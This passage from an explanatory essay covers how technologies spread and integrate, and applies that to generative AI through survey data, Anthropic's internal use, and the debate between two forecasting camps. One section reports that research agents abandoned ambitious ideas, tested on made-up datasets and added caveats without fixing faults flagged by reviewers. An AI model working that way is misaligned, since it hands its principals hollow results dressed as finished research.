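They measured AI use on a scale and reported the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a common measure of how much factories vary. In the 2021 survey, an increase of that size was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, industry, management and other technology. When they followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2%.

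Growth then picked up. Between 2017 and 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in employment and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker. This fits the J-curve, but the recovery in productivity was much smaller than the earlier loss. The growth figures also cover only firms that survived, so they probably overstate AI's benefits. McElheran and colleagues could not identify when adopters came out ahead.

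They also reported a much larger loss of 44%. They estimated it by comparing factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with factories whose managers did not, assuming that such expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. Nobody can fully test that assumption. The estimate also applies only to factories that would adopt AI if they had the expertise but not otherwise. Few of these factories kept much of their information in digital form, so they may have had poor data for an AI system to learn from. They made up only about 3% of the sample, so the 44% is not a forecast for a typical factory.

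The factories' records suggest that at least some of the losses were real, not errors of measurement. AI use led to more half-finished goods waiting between stages of production, more robots and, at first, fewer workers. McElheran and colleagues suggest one way such losses can happen. An AI system that controls a production line may have to try many settings to find the best one, and the factory loses output whenever the system tries a bad one.

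The researchers estimate that from 2012 to 2017, AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about a dozen years and lower productivity in older ones. Factories more than 25 years old also tended to drop established management practices when they adopted AI. Fewer of their ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers calculate that losing these practices could account for roughly half of the productivity loss at old factories.

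The researchers cite an earlier study of an American car plant to explain why such practices matter. Workers there wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the job for everyone who did it. If an AI system replaces that arrangement, a factory may lose knowledge that nobody had thought to record. Sunk cost therefore can't fully explain why old factories struggle, because some of their old practices were still useful.

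### How uses and technology change each other

Historians of technology say that a technology's purpose changes while everything else adapts to it. This section has so far treated that purpose as fixed.

Thomas Hughes compared the growth of electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London in *Networks of Power* (1983). The first power companies mainly sold light, so their generators were busy in the evening and idle for much of the day. In Chicago, Samuel Insull sought daytime customers by offering low prices to streetcar lines and factories. Their demand justified larger generators, which made electricity cheaper and attracted still more uses. London had the same science, but its many small local authorities guarded their powers. On the eve of the First World War, the city had 65 electricity suppliers using ten frequencies. Hughes concluded that engineers, businesses and governments had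 shaped the technology together, and that a large system gathers momentum and becomes hard to redirect.

In a 2002 article on technological transitions, Frank Geels studied how steamships replaced sailing ships. Early steam engines burned too much coal for ships to carry cargo across an ocean at a profit. They survived in what Geels calls niches, uses where people would put up with a technology's faults because they badly needed one of its strengths. Steamboats worked on rivers, and steam tugs pulled sailing ships in and out of harbour. Governments later paid steamship companies to carry mail, because they wanted it to arrive on time. Each use brought in money and experience that helped make the next possible. Steamships came to long-distance cargo late, after engines had improved and the Suez Canal had opened in 1869, and by then ports and shipyards had changed as well.

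People also used computers for things their designers hadn't planned. According to David, the microprocessor began as a part for a more flexible calculator. In the 1970s, offices bought dedicated word processors to produce contracts, purchase orders and legal documents. Personal computers had largely replaced these machines by the late 1980s, and office workers were soon doing desktop publishing and making slides, which had hardly been part of their jobs before.

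Histories like these make integration look smoother than it was, because we know which uses succeeded. David warns that people also spend years on "blind alleys". At the time, people can't easily tell a blind alley from the next important use.

### What this means for safety tests

A test for a particular use has to specify the task, the users and what counts as a failure, and calibrating it requires records of real harm. If the use is still changing, all three specifications can change, and the records may describe something people no longer do.

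An inspector in 1825 could have studied river steamboats thoroughly and still learned little about what salt water does to a boiler on an ocean crossing, because hardly anyone was crossing oceans by steam yet.

Testers therefore can't finish a test for a use before that use has settled. They can start much earlier, though, because some properties matter in nearly every use, such as whether a boiler holds its pressure or whether a chatbot invents facts. Uses also settle at different times, so a good test for one can exist while another is still changing. This supports the stronger reading of the DeepMind claim, that tests depend on uses, but the claim applies to each use separately, not to the technology as a whole.

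Testing can also help settle how a technology is used. A hospital may refuse to adopt a system until somebody has tested it, while the testers are waiting to see how hospitals use it. A limited trial can break this deadlock, just as an early buyer can break the one between makers and users.

### Which delays depend on the technology?

When a technology gets cheaper or better, the delay caused by old equipment shrinks the most. Users also take less risk by investing before they know what the maker will do next. Delays from skills, law and the discovery of uses shrink less, because they depend on people gaining experience and institutions reaching decisions. The delay from complementary investment shrinks only in part, since software gets cheaper but persuading a department to change its routines may not get easier.

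McElheran and colleagues asked factory managers in 2021 what mainly prevented or delayed their use of AI:

| Main barrier | Share of factories |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| No suitable use | 28% |
| Lack of expertise | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
| Uncertainty about regulation or standards | 1% |
| No barrier | 6% |

The answers suggest that lower prices would help a good deal, but "cost" may include the cost of reorganising, which a cheaper AI system wouldn't necessarily reduce. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a factory's use of cloud computing and older forecasting software predicted whether it used AI, but its earlier productivity did not. They take this as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier. More than a quarter of managers saw no suitable use for AI, which a lower price alone wouldn't change.

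Very few factories were waiting mainly for rules or standards, which is evidence that missing standards are not a major reason integration is slow, at least in manufacturing. The shares add up to about 100%, so each manager seems to have named only one barrier, and standards may have been a lesser concern for many more. Hospitals might also have answered differently, because a faulty diagnosis can injure a patient, while a faulty forecast in a factory usually wastes materials.

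## Do newer technologies spread faster?

Three technologies are too few to show whether these delays are getting shorter, so economists have compared dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. New technologies now reach most countries much sooner after their invention than they did in the nineteenth century, but it is far less certain whether countries also reorganise around them sooner.

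### Estimating when a technology arrived

The usual measure is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in use in a given country. Few governments recorded the year a truck was first used, but many counted the trucks on their roads every year. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates arrival dates from the curve that such counts follow over time.

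In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, because the first few versions of it add a lot to what producers can do and later versions add less. A country where use is still climbing steeply probably started recently, and one where growth has settled down probably started long ago. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simplified version of the equation:

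$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the amount of use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag, so $t - \tau - D$ is the number of years since the technology arrived. $\beta_1$ sets the overall level of use, $\beta_2$ is the steady growth that continues in the long run, and $\beta_3$ is the strength of the early burst. The growth rate in any year is then

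$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \beta_2 + \frac{\beta_3}{t - \tau - D}$$

Suppose that $\beta_2$ is 0.02, $\beta_3$ is 1, and the technology was invented in 1880. If use in one country is growing by 12% a year in 1950, the technology must have arrived there ten years earlier, in 1940, because 0.02 + 1/10 = 0.12. The lag is therefore 60 years. If use in another country is growing by 4% a year in 1950, the technology arrived there fifty years earlier, in 1900, after a lag of 20 years.

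The researchers fit the whole curve, not just one year, and allow for each country's income. They also have to assume that $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the same in every country. Comin and Hobijn took both values from American data. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) tested part of this assumption by letting the curvature differ between countries. In 94% of cases the difference was too small to rule out a common value.

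The results are still estimates from a fitted curve, and some are odd. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn dated the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japanese companies were already running steamships in the 1870s. Their equation fitted Japan's record very badly because it doesn't account for the loss of almost the whole Japanese merchant fleet in the Second World War.

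### Two centuries of shorter lags

Comin and Hobijn found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri found 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and his co-authors at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) added mobile networks and clean energy, for a total of 31 technologies, and found 41 years. The three averages aren't independent evidence, because they come from much the same historical data and nearly the same method.

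The average hides a very wide range. These are some of the lags that Fink and colleagues estimated (2G, 3G and 4G are successive generations of mobile phone network):

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Countries with a usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 29 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 |
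| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 23 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 43 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

To summarise the trend, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the lag:

$$\ln D = 4.350 - 0.0111 \times (\text{year of invention} - 1820)$$

The expected lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented. Over a century, this multiplies the lag by $e^{-1.11}$, or 0.33, reducing it by about two-thirds. The line gives a lag of 77 years for a technology invented in 1820 and 26 years for one invented in 1920.

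Most of the shortening in adoption lags happened in developing economies. Lags there fell by 70% per century (a coefficient of -0.0122), compared with about half in advanced economies (-0.0068). The two trend lines cross at around 1980, which would mean that developing economies now get new inventions first. But WIPO says advanced economies are still the early adopters, so the lines are unreliable if extended far.

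The trend is also older than the internet. In their draft, Comin and Hobijn calculated that the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and that this rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950.

### How good is the evidence for the newest technologies?

Fink and colleagues report that for technologies invented after 1990, lags fell by 5.7% with each later year of invention, about six times the earlier rate. But the group includes only three technologies: 2G, 3G and 4G.

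The data for 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within range of a signal, while the data for cars measure how many cars there are. A network can cover a village where nobody owns a phone, so the lags for these networks measure availability, whereas the lag for cars measures use. Coverage also can't exceed 100%, so its curve flattens regardless of when the network arrived.

The choice of invention date matters just as much. Fink and colleagues date 4G from 2009, when a commercial service opened in Norway. They date solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, and electric cars from 1973, when General Motors showed a prototype, although electric taxis operated in London and New York in the 1890s. Dating 4G from its commercial launch leaves out the years of development that the other lags include. 4G is also an improved version of an existing technology. If its lag were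 counted from the first cellphone in 1973, it would average 38 years instead of two.

Only 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs gave a usable estimate, and for 2G only 23 of 110 did. The method can fail when records are noisy, are distorted by war or other upheaval, or begin long after a technology arrived. The 2G records begin in 2000, nine years after the first service, and many countries had probably passed the steep part of the adoption curve by then. Only 12 of the observations behind the post-1990 trend come from advanced economies.

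The usable estimates can be rough too. To allow for error, the researchers kept any result that placed a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention. That margin is small compared with the telegraph's lag, but it is five times the average lag for 4G.

They don't discuss a further bias, which is that countries a new technology hasn't reached yet are left out of its average. Their data end in 2023, so nobody could have observed a 4G lag longer than 14 years, while a lag for the telegraph could run to well over a century. This probably makes recent lags look somewhat shorter than they will turn out to be. It can't fully explain the shorter lags, though, because mobile broadband covers more than 96% of the world's people, according to *Facts and Figures 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

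The abstract of the WIPO paper gives an average lag of 15 years for "post-2000" technologies, but this figure is unreliable because the only two in the data are 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years. The paper's table implies an average of about 16.5 years for all technologies invented since 1950, so the date in the abstract may be wrong.

The long-run trend remains despite most of these problems. Without the three mobile networks, the coefficient is -0.0092, which still means a fall of 60% per century. Comin and Mestieri, who studied no technology newer than the internet, found a fall of about 65%.

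### Some new technologies are still slow

Recent lags depend heavily on the kind of technology. Solar power has taken longer to reach the average country in the sample than electricity did, although it was invented 72 years later. Among the ten technologies in the data that date from 1950 to 1983, lags do not decline steadily, and most of the longest are for energy and transport technologies.

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the difference to infrastructure, such as the chargers and stronger grid that electric cars need. Some technologies also spend decades in development before anyone can buy them. Using figures from the International Energy Agency, WIPO reports that solar panels took 29 years to go from prototype to market in Germany, and another 25 to reach 1% of the market. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average from discovery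 to regulatory approval. Once farmers could buy modified cotton, it spread to 80% of cotton land in about ten years in the United States and five in South Africa. South Africa was faster partly because it had streamlined its approvals.

Generative AI is at the other extreme because it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have. WIPO says ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. It counts from the product's release in November 2022, not from the invention of the language models behind it, and includes a country once a few people there have tried it. WIPO marks generative AI on its chart of falling lags but left it out of the underlying analysis for lack of long-run data.

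### Does wider and deeper use come sooner?

Once a product reaches a country, the share of people who own it also seems to grow faster than it used to. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, measured how long 31 electrical household goods took to get from one level of ownership to a higher one in the United States between 1923 and 1996. According to WIPO's summary, a product in the mid-twentieth century could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Rising incomes helped, as did networks already in place, such as broadcasting for television. But a household can start using a microwave oven without reorganising anything, so these goods are a poor guide to how quickly factories or hospitals adopt new technologies.

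Wide availability doesn't guarantee wide use either. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade body, reported that 96% of the world's people lived within range of mobile internet but only 58% used it on a device of their own. The internet took six years on average to arrive in the countries that Fink and colleagues could measure. Yet four decades after its invention, only 23% of people in low-income countries use it, compared with 94% in high-income countries, according to ITU.

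The same curves give a rough measure of depth, meaning how much a country uses a technology after allowing for income. A lower curve means less use, while a curve further to the right means the country got the technology later. Because this measure treats each country as a single adopter, it doesn't separate the share of people who use a technology from how much each of them uses it.

Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags had converged between rich and poor countries while depth of use had diverged. For each year later a technology was invented, its use outside the West was 0.5% lower relative to use in the West, which compounds to almost 40% over a century. Fink and colleagues found a smaller decline, about 25% per century, for technologies invented before 1990. In their data, the average country used railways for freight at 74% of the level in advanced economies, but personal computers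 at 50% and the internet at 44%. The gap appears to narrow for 2G, 3G and 4G, but the data for those networks measure coverage rather than use.

By contrast, an older study, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. The findings may be compatible, because late adopters can catch up quickly at first and still level off well below the leaders.

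Neither result shows whether use deepens faster in the leading countries. Fink and colleagues measured depth relative to the average for advanced economies, so the average for those countries is zero for every technology, however much people there used it. Their finding that depth in advanced economies doesn't change with the date of invention therefore follows from the measure, though they interpret it as a sign of consistently heavy use.

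For the leading countries, the dates of the American productivity surges are a better guide to integration. Computers took at least as long as electricity to have a clear effect on national productivity, although the average adoption lag was 49 years for electricity and only 14 for personal computers. Two disputed cases can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that integration has sped up as arrival has. If integration hasn't sped up, people in most countries now use a new technology for more years than they used to before their workplaces and institutions adapt to it.

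## Is AI following the older pattern?

So far, AI is following the older pattern in most workplaces. Generative AI reached users faster than the personal computer did, but most workers use it for a small part of their jobs or not at all, and most companies report no effect on their profits. The main exceptions are the companies that build AI, where AI now does most of the programming and some of the research. Most people who expect AI to break the pattern expect that to start at these companies.

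### How many people use it, and for what

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. They describe their latest results in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults who use generative AI rose from 45% to 62%, and the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. (The 40% of adults that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for August 2024 was an early estimate from the same survey.)

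These figures measure breadth. To find out what people do with AI, the researchers had to ask about particular tasks. The US Labor Department's database of occupations lists about 2,000 tasks, too many to ask everyone about, so the researchers first asked for each person's occupation. They then showed each person the ten tasks the database rates as most important in that occupation and asked which ones they did. They also asked people who used AI at work which of those tasks it regularly helped them complete. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

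In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But adoption was above 50% in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks, and no task reached 70%. Adoption is much higher by occupation than by task because people in the same job use AI for different tasks. If ten analysts all do the same ten tasks, and eight of them use AI for two tasks each, the adoption rate for the occupation is 80%. The average rate for a task is only 16%, because AI is used in 16 of the 100 combinations of analyst and task.

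Even the task figures don't really measure depth. A task counts if AI regularly helps with it, whether the AI does a minute's work or nearly all of it. Workers also can't report new kinds of work that AI has made possible, because the tasks come from an existing list. And the researchers pooled answers from nine months when use was rising, so the figures are probably a little low for May 2026.

Use is highest among people who work with text, data and code. About 87% of computer research scientists use AI, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. AI is most commonly used to read documents for technical information, and 61% of the people who do this task use AI for it. Nobody reported using it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

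Some of the low figures have little to do with AI's abilities. Economists often predict adoption from "exposure" scores, which rate how suitable a job is for AI. The predicted rate for medical secretaries was 61%, but only 17% use AI. Workers also use AI less than predicted to prescribe treatments or check documents for compliance. The St. Louis Fed article attributes this to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. By contrast, 71% of special education teachers and 49% of laundry workers use AI, about twice the predicted rates.

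In most occupations, only a minority of people use AI, and age, education and sex explain little about who does. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. They may have learned by using it, the same process that slowed earlier technologies, but people who find AI especially useful probably also started earlier.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares several surveys and finds that nearly 90% of Americans who use generative AI do so every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Two of the surveys show use at work rising towards 50% of workers, while a third survey shows a decline.

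The Stanford researchers also report a survey of senior executives in seven countries, taken between May and July 2026. In most countries, the executives expected fewer firms to use generative AI in future, though they expected other kinds of AI to spread. This forecast is odd, but some executives may have been thinking of chatbots and not of AI built into other software.

### Why do the surveys disagree?

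Estimates of AI use in the United States differ by a factor of four, even for the same few weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank:

| Survey, late 2025 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
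| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workers whose employer uses large language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

Most of the gap comes from differences in firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

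Different measures of AI adoption can give different figures and all be correct. Suppose a town has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with a thousand. Fifteen of the small firms use AI, and so does the big one. Then 16% of the town's firms use AI, but those firms employ 58% of its workers. If half the workers at those firms use AI themselves, 29% of all workers use it.

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. By that measure, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of about 10%. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and reported adoption among manufacturers immediately more than doubled. Much of the apparent rise from 10% to 18% therefore came from the new question.

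Allen also suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, some employees used it without telling their managers, which would have led company surveys to understate AI use.

### Profits and productivity

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. National figures show no obvious jump either. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May that economic growth was average and unemployment was still below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he takes this as a sign that the older pattern fits much of the evidence so far.

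A simple calculation shows why light use has little effect on the economy. If workers use AI for a share $h$ of their working hours, and it makes them more productive by a fraction $g$ during those hours, then output per hour across the economy rises by about

$$\Delta \approx h \times g$$

In an August 2024 estimate cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours ($h$), which raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of the range imply that AI raises output by 25% during the hours people use it ($g$). The larger productivity gain is about half of what computing and telecommunications added to American output per hour in each year of the late 1990s. For AI to raise output per hour by 10% at the same $g$, people would have to use it for 40% of their working hours.

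People use AI more now than in 2024, so the gain should be larger, but official statistics may not show all of it. If firms are spending heavily on reorganisation, the J-curve predicts that measured productivity will lag behind true productivity. This also makes the flat profit figure hard to interpret, because a firm getting nothing from AI and a firm in the third year of a good project could both report no effect.

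Some people who work on AI also expect a long wait. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) describes AI as a compounding revolution that could take a century. He observes that it has given most people hardly any tangible new goods, and that it would have been very easy to forget during a few weeks away from work.

### Inside the AI companies

AI companies look very different from the older pattern. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

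Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how work at the company changed. Until 2023, people wrote code and documents on their laptops, as at other technology companies. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying these into their files. From 2025 they used agents, AI systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own, and these came to write and edit entire files. This is the kind of integration that mattered for earlier technologies, because people reorganized their work around the machine, and it took only a few years.

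Anthropic is unusual, though. It is young, its staff know the technology better than almost anyone, and programmers can test much of their code automatically. It also has a reason to publicise high figures because it sells Claude, and it based the 26% on ratings from its own models. The speed of change there still fits the history of electricity, in which new firms had an advantage because they had no old factory to rebuild.

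Writing 90% of the code also isn't the same as doing 90% of the work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that works for customers. He estimates that the coding was only about a third of the work to begin with. If a fraction $f$ of a job becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

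$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

With $f = 1/3$ and $k = 10$, $S$ is about 1.43, so engineers finish 43% more projects in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, they would finish only 50% more. Factory owners who switched to group drive faced the same limit, because the coal they saved was a small part of their costs.

The limit rises quickly if AI takes over more of the job. With $f = 0.9$ and the same $k$, the job becomes more than five times faster, so the 26% estimate may matter more than the 90% figure. A system that leads research also chooses what to try and judges the results, which is the part of the work that Narayanan says AI isn't compressing.

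Outside tests of that ability have been less favourable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

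The agents did all the engineering without help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose. When automated reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

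Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Narayanan and Kapoor were both on the team, so readers who doubt their general view may want to check the reviews and logs, most of which the team published. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

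In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, but that each stage between a new method and its economic effects has its own speed limit, so speeding up the first stage does little to speed up the last. In July 2026, Narayanan said that the last stage, in which organisations and laws change, had hardly begun.

The need to learn in the real world limits how fast AI products develop. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades, because they couldn't put many more cars on the road until the existing ones were safe enough. Much of the knowledge needed to build a product is also tacit, and companies may be unwilling to share their private data with an AI developer. Developers may therefore have to learn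 the same lessons slowly in one industry after another.

Habit limits how quickly users adopt new AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that, nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Organisations and laws change less predictably because many parties often have to agree. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

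Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of statistical models to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of the organisations used simple, decades-old methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail, as hospitals learned from a tool for predicting sepsis.

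Reliability is a further obstacle. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can safely give it those and leave the rest to people. If another agent fails at random 30% of the time, someone has to check all its work. Most tests would give both agents the same score. Narayanan and his colleagues measured several aspects of reliability separately, including whether agents succeed consistently, cope with small changes and recognise their own failures. Over roughly two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

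The survey evidence from 2026 mostly fits this account. Medical secretaries and nurses use AI much less than programmers, and people in most jobs use it for a few tasks they can check. The surveys don't show how long this pattern will last, because a technology that takes ten years to spread can look much the same in its fourth year as one that takes forty.

### Does AI need factories to be rebuilt?

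The best-known critics of this argument wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month. In it, AI companies automate their own research and soon produce systems far more capable than people. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *Abnormal Technology* argues in part that AI requires much less of its users than electricity did.

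A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. The project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads.

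Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these uses are more modest than they sound. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is probably due largely to how the researchers chose their doctors and worded their questions. AI as Normal Technology describes a product that everyone can open as deployed but not yet diffused, because its users haven't changed how they work.

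The critics are right that AI does not face one obstacle that delayed electricity, since it runs on phones and computers people already own. But access is now nearly universal and use is still shallow, which suggests that the need to reorganise work is slowing adoption more than price is.

The AI Futures Project also objects to measuring AI by hours of use. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed retailing, and an official could ask a chatbot to design a country's tariffs in a single session. The objection has become stronger with agents. A programmer may spend ten minutes writing instructions for a day's work by an agent, so hours of use could fall as the AI does more.

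### Can AI do the reorganising?

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an AI system can help with its own adoption by rewriting old software, drafting new procedures and training staff to follow them. The AI Futures Project's reply describes people using AI at work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, and AI helping with the technical and bureaucratic work of retrofitting factories. Very advanced systems might persuade officials to cut red tape.

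AI could shorten several of the delays that slowed earlier technologies, because complementary investment is largely skilled office work, which current AI does best. With AI, a firm might convert twenty years of records to a new format in a week. Other delays depend less on labour. A trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner, even if AI writes up the results quickly, and two hospitals still have to agree on who is liable for a mistake.

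Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, but they don't treat such delays as permanent. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation that will study these bottlenecks and ask, for example, whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of integration. They also think institutions need serious reform.

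There is little evidence on whether AI speeds up reorganisation. Anthropic's experience suggests that it can in a software company. The 2021 census data on American factories suggest otherwise, since AI use was associated with lower productivity at first. But those systems predicted defects and breakdowns, and couldn't do tasks such as writing a training manual.

### What if AI speeds up its own development?

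The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 60%, according to Thompson.

*AI 2027* argues that self-improvement would weaken most of the speed limits. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and their staff are good at using them, so diffusion inside these companies is fast. The resulting systems could learn from far fewer examples. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so on this view AI need not take the decades that self-driving cars did. *AI 2027* also argues that the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption in the average office would not hold up progress.

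Narayanan answers that the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a system tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that raise a score. Researchers have used simpler forms of this for years. At the other extreme, a system replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects the fastest progress on goals that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Even if a system did improve itself in the laboratory, its wider use would still have to wait for trials, laws and customers, so he expects the economic effects to take a couple of decades.

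Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. If it is wrong, they don't expect it to be only slightly wrong, because each side's predictions follow from its own account of what causes change.

In May 2026, AI as Normal Technology said that its case for slow economic change doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. The amount of harm depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, so slow integration alone doesn't protect against misuse.

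### Which observations would favour each side?

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if anyone builds and deploys such a system within ten years, the slow view will have been wrong. The three members of the *AI 2027* group gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its development. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can develop it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the world.

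So both sides expected broad, shallow use in 2026, and the surveys can't yet decide between them. Their arguments do imply different results over the next several years:

| What to measure | Slow view | Fast view |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for which most workers use AI | The share grows over decades, and risky tasks come last | The share jumps within a few years, including for risky tasks |
| Reliability of agents | It improves slowly and separately for each use | It catches up as general ability improves |
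| Reorganisation of ordinary firms | It waits for people, partners and laws | Firms leave much of it to AI and finish sooner |
| Speed of research at AI companies | New bottlenecks appear as AI takes over each part | It keeps rising as AI takes over whole projects |

So far, results for the first two rows support the slow view, although use is still rising and the reliability figures stop in mid-2026. There is little good data on the third row.

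The fourth matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Claude's estimated share of leadership in Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is the kind of change the fast view predicts. But that share doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, *AI 2027*'s own follow-up puts AI's speed-up of research at only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. It puts the revenue of leading AI companies at 80% of the prediction, so customers were evidently buying AI nearly as fast as the scenario assumed.

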